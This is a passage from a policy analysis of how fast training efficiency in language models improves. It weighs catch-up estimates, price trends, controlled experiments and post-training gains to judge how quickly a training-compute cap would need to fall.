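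If the boundary stayed still, top scores at a given level of pre-training compute did not rise, which is hard to reconcile with efficiency improving several-fold a year. But the test counts how many models exceed the boundary, so a few exceptionally efficient models could exceed it without changing the result much, and those models matter most for a cap. The result for mathematics is also consistent with Mertens and colleagues, who found faster progress in mathematics than on a general test.

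### Applying the estimates under a cap

Every central estimate of a yearly rate above lies between 2.7-fold and 20-fold, so a flat cap would probably lose its margin quickly if efficiency improved at historical rates. Those rates may not hold under a cap, because developers trained ever larger models and ran more experiments during the years studied. Release date in the equations stands for everything that changed over time, including the growth of compute for research. A reader commenting on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of such estimates, objects that they cannot be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because compute itself produces better algorithms.

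A falling cap would also push developers towards much smaller runs than those at the frontier. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that extremely small models built with every modern method could match much larger ones. Like the decline rule, *A Rosetta Stone* assumes that the efficiency rate is the same at every scale, because it lacks the data to test this.

Governments could repeat the fits with models trained under the cap, but they would have to wait for reliable answers. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot give dependable results for periods shorter than several years, while Heim and Koessler want regulators to review thresholds every couple of months. *A Rosetta Stone* tested a faster warning system on artificial data. The system usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months, but when there was no acceleration,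 it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

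## Estimates from the cheapest model at each capability level, and from prices

A more direct way to measure the efficiency rate is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute any developer has used to reach it. This method needs no equation linking compute to performance. It also measures the progress of the most efficient developers, which is the progress a cap has to offset. Epoch AI calls it the "lines on a graph" approach.

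To apply it, a researcher chooses a test score and lists every model that has reached it, in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that set a record by using less training compute than all earlier ones, plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates, and fits a straight line. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the efficiency rate is

a = 10^s

For example, if the record for a score fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in one year, s would be 1 and a would be 10. The method measures catch-up progress, because the first model on each line already had the capability.

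### An estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few figures, and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He then fitted a line for every fifth point on the index:

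| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
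| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

Scher combined the lines by averaging their slopes, with weights he chose by judgement. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line is based on two models released weeks apart. The weighted average is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60; this is a halving time of 2 months. The median of all twelve lines is 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months.

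Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the line for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted average falls to about 25-fold. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Scher accepts that training methods did not improve ten-fold in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000-fold for this score, which is also too high to take literally. The median is the better summary because a single extreme line barely affects it.

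### Comparing two models at a time

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, the usual formula gives

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one eleventh of the older model's. It still scores higher than the older model on most tests when it reasons before answering. An eleven-fold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 47-fold a year. The same reduction would have taken 7.1 months at 57-fold a year, about 10 months at 16-fold, and more than two years at 3-fold.

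The newer model's lengthy reasoning explains some of its advantage, but probably not all of it. Scher also compared the two base models, before post-training, and found their abilities very close. The pair is still a favourable case, since Scher picked models that were near the record for efficiency when they came out.

Epoch AI gives an example with a much slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI converted the higher score into a compute saving by looking at how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's models that do not reason before answering. It estimated that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which compounds to about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years.

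Timing may explain part of the difference. A comparison over five years averages slower and faster periods, while the Qwen models cover less than one year, when progress may have been unusually fast. The comparison with GPT-3 also depends on the estimated relation between compute and MMLU scores, which the Qwen comparison does not need.

### Objections to the estimate

One critic argued that Scher's results came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. Almost any later model would look efficient beside them. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with such models and with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The distinction matters for a cap because developers can eliminate waste only once, so a rate inflated by wasteful early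 models would not continue.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the results. The table shows this rerun and several others:

| Models included | Weighted average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 57× | 16× |
| Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 44× | 16× |
| Only those with the most reliable compute figures | 47× | 13× |
| All those with any compute figure | 55× | 70× |
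| Only those released since July 2024 | 71× | 17× |

The critic still thought the drop from 57 to 44 was large for removing two models, and saw the spread of the results as the main evidence against the method. Another of Scher's tests, in which he removed one record-setting model at a time and refitted each line, supports this concern. At a score of 20, where eight models had set records, the rate stayed between 8-fold and 33-fold. At a score of 10, where only three had, removing a single model could change the rate from 70-fold to 1.2-fold or 10 million-fold. Scher replies that he is not confident in any particular number, only that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year. The critic agrees that 3-fold is too low.

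Errors in the compute figures also tend to push the estimate up. If a model's figure is too low, it sets a false record for low compute. If the figure is too high, the model usually drops out of the analysis, unless it was the first to reach its score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200-fold a year, before he corrected the figures for a couple of models.

Missing models can bias the result in either direction. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but Scher had no compute figure for it. If it took less compute than GPT-4, the line for a score of 5 starts too high and falls too steeply. The same may be true at higher scores, where OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and with less compute. But if some of the missing models set later records for reaching a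 score with the least compute, true progress was faster than the data show.

Scher accepts two further objections, that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) examined nine widely used benchmarks and found that six worked differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with leaked questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models but greatly changed the estimated distances between them. This is a point in favour of Scher's method, which depends only on which models pass a given score, whereas the statistical models that convert capability gains into compute also depend on the distances.

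Reasoning models achieve some of their scores by using more compute when they answer. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent saving may be compute that has moved from training to use. He doubts that this matters much for catastrophic risk, since using a model for a single harmful task costs little. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that today's models are still far from catastrophic, and that the cost of use matters for the most valuable work they can now do. For a cap that limits only training, the shift is a real gain in efficiency, because a developer can reach the same score with a smaller training run that stays under the cap. That gain may not continue at the same rate once most models reason.

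### A second application of the method

The appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies almost the same method to the paper's own capability index. It divides the index into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart). In each band, it starts with the first model that has a compute figure and fits a line through the later models that set new records for low compute, if there are at least three points. The ten bands with enough data have rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two highest, 400-fold and 300-fold, come from bands that largely overlap, so they may reflect the same few models.

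The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" and prefers its statistical estimate of 6-fold. To show how the method can go wrong, it compares GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A five-fold saving every month for a year would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Scher disagrees with the paper's preference because the statistical estimate relies on only 12 Llama models. Both approaches have too little data, but in different places, so it is somewhat reassuring that their central estimates are within a factor of two of each other.

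The same appendix measures how much capability improved at a fixed level of training compute, as it would under a flat cap. It compares models whose compute was within a factor of 1.4 of a chosen level and tracks the best of them over time. Across 19 levels, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Under the paper's central estimate of how capability depends on compute, 0.4 units a year is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11-fold a year. By the paper's formula, the time horizon of the best model at a given compute level would grow more than four-fold a year.

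### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher used his overall judgement to predict that within a year some developer would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one-twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The critic doubted the method but made a similar forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. A 3-fold reduction would lower the figure only to about 1.3 × 10^24, inside Scher's interval but outside the critic's. The critic added that benchmark scores probably exaggerate the underlying progress.

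Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, training DeepSeek's model in September 2025 would have taken almost four times the permitted compute. If either central forecast is right, a developer could have trained an equally capable model a year later with less than a third of the permitted compute. If the compute required fell 3-fold a year instead, training such a model would still have taken slightly more than the cap allowed.

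The deadline has passed, but current index scores can't be used to check either forecast because Artificial Analysis has revised the index. The leading models scored only 53 when it introduced version 4.3 in September 2026. Checking the forecasts would require testing newer models on the old version or retesting DeepSeek's model on the new one. It would also require compute figures for the small, efficient models most likely to hold the record.

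### The falling price of a given capability

Another kind of evidence is the price of using a model. Companies publish these prices but often keep training compute secret, so researchers have far more data on prices. If a given capability gets cheaper to use each year, better algorithms may be part of the reason.

Most early estimates used the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. When Scher applied his method to prices per token, he found a median fall of 37-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about 4-fold a year, but the fall at constant quality was larger because the newer model is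 far more capable.

Prices per token can also make progress look too fast, since reasoning models produce many more tokens for each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens it used by their price. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the equation

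ln(benchmark cost) = constant + b × ln(y / (1 − y)) + c × t

where y is again the model's score and t is time in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of exp(−c) each year. In their main analysis they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost:

| Benchmark | All models | Models with public weights | Public weights, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
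| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | too few models | too few models |

The second column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so rival providers should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The third column divides by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be 30%. They attribute the remaining factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

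The 90% interval for the hardware-adjusted GPQA figure runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. When all public-weight models are included, not only the cheapest at each capability level, the adjusted cost of a given GPQA score rose slightly. Before any adjustment, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Zhu finds a much slower decline between January 2025 and July 2026. Using about 21,000 published prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores, he estimates that the price per token for a model of constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. His alternative calculations range from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold. His index covers models across the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow those that offer the best performance for their cost. But even the lowest price among models above a given capability fell only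 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year in his data. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, and none came in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu cannot tell whether the price of completing a task fell or rose. He withdrew the result he reported in the first version of his paper because the data do not establish it. The number of tokens each model needs was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's result does not contradict theirs, because it is inconclusive and his data include only 14 of the 87 models in their study.

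### Why prices are a weak guide to training compute

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 3.2-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress. It takes the figure's similarity to the 3-fold rate for pre-training as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree, but the similarity could be a coincidence. It also regards the efficiency of running models as the ideal measure for its purpose, while a cap on training needs a different quantity.

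The cost of running a model for one token depends mainly on its number of parameters, while training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If developers increase both in proportion, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model that costs a third as much to run would then have taken a ninth of the compute to train, so a 3.2-fold yearly fall in running costs would imply an efficiency rate of about 10-fold a year.

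Developers can also cut running costs without saving any training compute. A model with half as many parameters and twice as much training text takes the same number of FLOP to train but costs about half as much per token to use. If it performs nearly as well as the larger model, the price of that capability falls even though the efficiency rate has not changed. Better software for running finished models can also lower prices without changing that rate. Prices also depend on how much profit companies seek, and a company may accept a loss to win customers.

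The price of using a model can rise even as training becomes more efficient. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took one eleventh as much compute as training Qwen2.5-72B, but the newer model used about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Judged by price, efficiency would appear to have fallen eleven-fold between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues find that, across the market, the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

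Scher treats the price evidence as a small reason to favour rates below 20-fold to 60-fold. Giving it more weight would be hard to justify, because the same fall in price could occur with no saving in training compute or with a saving much larger than the fall in price.

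## Controlled training experiments and the effect of scale

Statistical studies of published models struggle to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Experimenters can do this by training an old design and a new one on the same data and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old design needs three times as much, the gain is 3-fold. Researchers have done this for image recognition. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did it for language models, to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

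### Savings from individual innovations

The experiments began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components saved little compute. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Adam, now a standard method for adjusting parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67.

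The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 gives an expected 3.55-fold saving, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the older transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They suspect that the parts of each design suit one another, so an old part works worse in a modern model than in its original design. Even after adding savings reported in other papers, they could account for a total saving of less than 100-fold at this scale.

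### Savings that grow with scale

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the transformer, reads text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Using a transformer instead of an LSTM cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

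The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. For each design, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted the equation

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For a transformer built with 2017-era components it is 0.089, so the changes since then have hardly affected how well the design scales.

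A second saving that grows with scale comes from balancing model size against data. Under a scaling law published in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would have made the model about 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed in 2022 that model size and data should each grow about 10-fold for the same increase in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated the saving from published scaling laws, without training any models, and found that it stays below 10-fold over most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP but rises towards the top.

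Extrapolating the results to about 10^23 FLOP gives a total saving of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for 846-fold of this and the rebalancing for nearly 10-fold, which leaves about 2.5-fold for everything else. The total for 2012 to 2023 is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. That explains all but a factor of about three of the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. A revised version of the paper lowers the 2012–2023 total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

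### Applying the result to a lower cap

If savings grow with scale, a rate measured on the largest runs overstates the rate for the smaller runs that a cap allows. The two measured points give a rough illustration. The transformer's saving grew 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, so

saving ∝ C^(ln 4.1 / ln 30) ≈ C^0.42

At that power, a run 100 times smaller saves about a seventh as much. The fitted exponents give a similar power of 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), at which the smaller run saves a sixth as much.

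Suppose that after an agreement starts, developers find a new design that reduces the compute needed 20-fold at 10^26 FLOP, and that its saving depends on scale in the same way. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would save only about 3-fold, so a government that measured the gain at the frontier and cut the cap 20-fold would cut it far too much. At 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the level after five years of 3-fold yearly cuts, the older design would be better. This dependence on scale also makes violations more dangerous, since a secret training run at 10^26 FLOP would get the full 20-fold saving as well as the extra compute.

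Growth in compute can also look like a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues imagine developers who keep the same modern design and train it with more compute every year. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the modern design needs half as much compute as the transformer at every size. The comparison with the transformer is the relevant one for a cap, because developers already use transformers and cannot gain from adopting them again.

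*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the total saving from better algorithms would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Almost all of the smaller saving would still have come from the switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than a 3-fold yearly gain suggests, which weakens the case for also banning research on algorithms.

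That conclusion may be too optimistic for the caps that governments are considering. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the runs in Forethought's example, so innovations that depend on scale would save much more compute. In the experiments, the changes made to transformers since 2017 also depended little on scale. If future improvements resemble those, a lower cap would barely reduce their value.

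Other innovations may depend on scale more than the experiments suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network, give a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and within each study the saving grows with compute. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better in larger models, though it has no conclusive evidence.

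### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest runs in these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that the relationship between savings and scale might change at larger scales. The LSTM results are especially uncertain because few researchers have studied how to scale that design, and better training settings could narrow the gap.

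Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction to test how much the result depends on it. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over 11 years. The yearly rate is therefore much less sensitive than the total. If the loss at 10^16 FLOP also varies, the yearly rate ranges between 1.3-fold and 3.8-fold.

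The experiments also leave out post-training and do not test different datasets. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scaling up a few old innovations. It considers better data a more likely cause.

### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that recent progress has come mainly from training on material closer to the tasks people want models to do. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. As further evidence, he points out that Scale AI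 and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each earn roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI developers.

Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers combined seven publicly documented training methods, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable across different training data. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 relative to the oldest dataset, and the newest method reduced it by a factor of 3.7 relative to the oldest method.

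Using the newest method and dataset together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate savings would give. The researchers offer reasons why their annual rate is lower than the 3-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations, and they did not study synthetic data or material written by experts. Programming tests might also have given very different results.

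Millidge's essay and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* do not necessarily contradict each other, because the paper measures loss on a fixed kind of text, and data chosen to teach mathematics may improve benchmark scores without lowering that loss much. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader noted that the paper explains all but a factor of about three of the historical gain without mentioning data, which seems to leave little room for Millidge's argument. One of the paper's co-authors replied that they do not claim that data must fill the remaining gap or that their result explains improvements in capability more broadly.

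The main question for a cap is whether gains from data also depend on scale, and some evidence suggests that they are larger in small runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10% or 30% of a dataset, or on all of it. The strictest selection worked best with little compute, but looser selections overtook it as compute grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large models trained for long enough benefit even from supposedly poor data.

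A falling cap would push developers towards the sizes where careful data selection helps most. A rate measured at the frontier could therefore understate their gains from data and overstate their gains from new designs. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger at the size of a proposed cap. Data still matters well above the size of these experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the developers of one dataset claimed a 10-fold saving, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

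### Byrnes's breakdown of progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models into five kinds. The first is improvements to the core design and training method. Apart from the transformer itself, he estimates that these have raised efficiency less than 10-fold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second kind lets models handle longer texts, and he cannot say how much it contributes. The third makes better use of particular hardware, which lowers costs but generally does not change the number of FLOP, so it matters little for a cap. The fourth is better data. The fifth includes changes such as reinforcement learning, which he considers important but hard to express as a gain in efficiency.

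As a rough check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that performs about as well and cost $73. He suggests the 600-fold fall in cost could come from a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from better use of it, 5-fold from better training methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two would matter for a cap set in FLOP. Together they would reduce the compute needed 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

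One reader objected that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed many that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use. The reader estimated that one of them, a newer method for adjusting parameters called Muon, cuts the compute needed about 2-fold by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his estimate for improvements to the core design from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

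The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 model from Google DeepMind, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 but matched them on a test of common sense. Neither distillation nor synthetic data could explain the difference, and the reader saw no obvious algorithmic cause. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could be the reason.

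Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements as algorithmic. Another reader answered that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be higher than in the past. Amodei can also see methods that his company keeps secret, while the experiments mostly cover published ones.

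The table compares the rates from this evidence.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency rate | Life of a flat cap, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised | Designs and model–data balance, 2012–2023 | 2.1× a year | 6.2 years |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public training methods and datasets, 2019–2025 | 1.57× a year | 10 years |
| Byrnes, nanochat comparison | Training methods and data, 2019–2026 | 1.7× a year | 8.7 years |

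These rates are below 3-fold a year, but governments should not plan around them, because all three leave out important sources of progress. They are better read as a rough minimum for what published pre-training methods and data have contributed. They also give little evidence on whether researchers with less compute would invent less.

Experiments closer to the size of a proposed cap would be more useful and need not be expensive. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. At peak speed, 16 H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week, so a government could afford to compare many combinations of design and data at that size before setting a schedule.

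## Whether post-training, distillation and inference count

Most of the evidence so far concerns pre-training. A developer can also improve a model after pre-training, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or let it compute for longer each time someone uses it. To account for these methods, governments can count the compute they use towards the cap, lower the cap faster, or leave more margin at the start.

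Which compute counts toward the cap affects how fast the cap has to fall, because any improvement from uncounted compute looks like an efficiency gain. Suppose a cap covers only pre-training, and a developer uses ten times as much compute for post-training as it did a year earlier. The model improves while its counted compute stays the same, so efficiency seems to rise even if nobody has found a better method. If the cap covered post-training too, the developer would have to fit the extra compute under it.

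### Gains from post-training

Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model trained with C FLOP performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, then

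compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore at least 20-fold. The table gives this and other examples, including some that involve no training at all:

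| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
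| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Running copies of the model as an agent (LATS) | Over 10× on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200× |

Epoch AI puts the usual gain from a single technique at 5-fold to 30-fold. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' results and could often calculate only a lower bound. Each also applies to particular tests, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything. The gains can't simply be multiplied together, because it is unclear how much the techniques add to one another.

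Reasoning models have been the largest change since then. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The estimate uses a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pre-training compute. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the original models.

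Part of the gain comes from longer thinking, not from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows roughly how much each contributes. Epoch AI finds that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. Because the effects multiply, a 10-fold gain would mean about 3.2-fold from each. The comparison doesn't fully separate them, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5. It also assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

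None of this gives a yearly rate. The main estimate of one that Epoch AI knows of is 3-fold a year, from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it. Outside researchers cannot do much better while developers publish so little about their post-training compute.

### How much compute post-training uses

The few figures available differ enormously. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) compares the compute that three developers used for reinforcement learning with the compute used to pre-train the original model:

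| Model | Reinforcement learning | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |

Nvidia and Microsoft could use so little compute partly because they first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini respectively. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and released it only four months after o1. The tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage.

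By early 2026, post-training could take more compute than pre-training. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than the original pre-training. It gives no figure in FLOP. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

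A cap that left out post-training would miss more than half the compute of a model like Composer 1.5. If governments count post-training, developers can still move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but their total cannot exceed the cap. Post-training methods would still improve, so the rate at which the cap falls has to account for this.

Inspectors would need to adjust their compute estimates for reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. An inspector who applied the middle of the pre-training range to a reinforcement learning run would estimate about twice its actual FLOP.

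### Trading training compute for inference compute

A model often performs better, with no change to its parameters, when it reasons for longer or when a user asks it for many answers and selects the best. A smaller model with more inference compute can therefore sometimes match a larger one.

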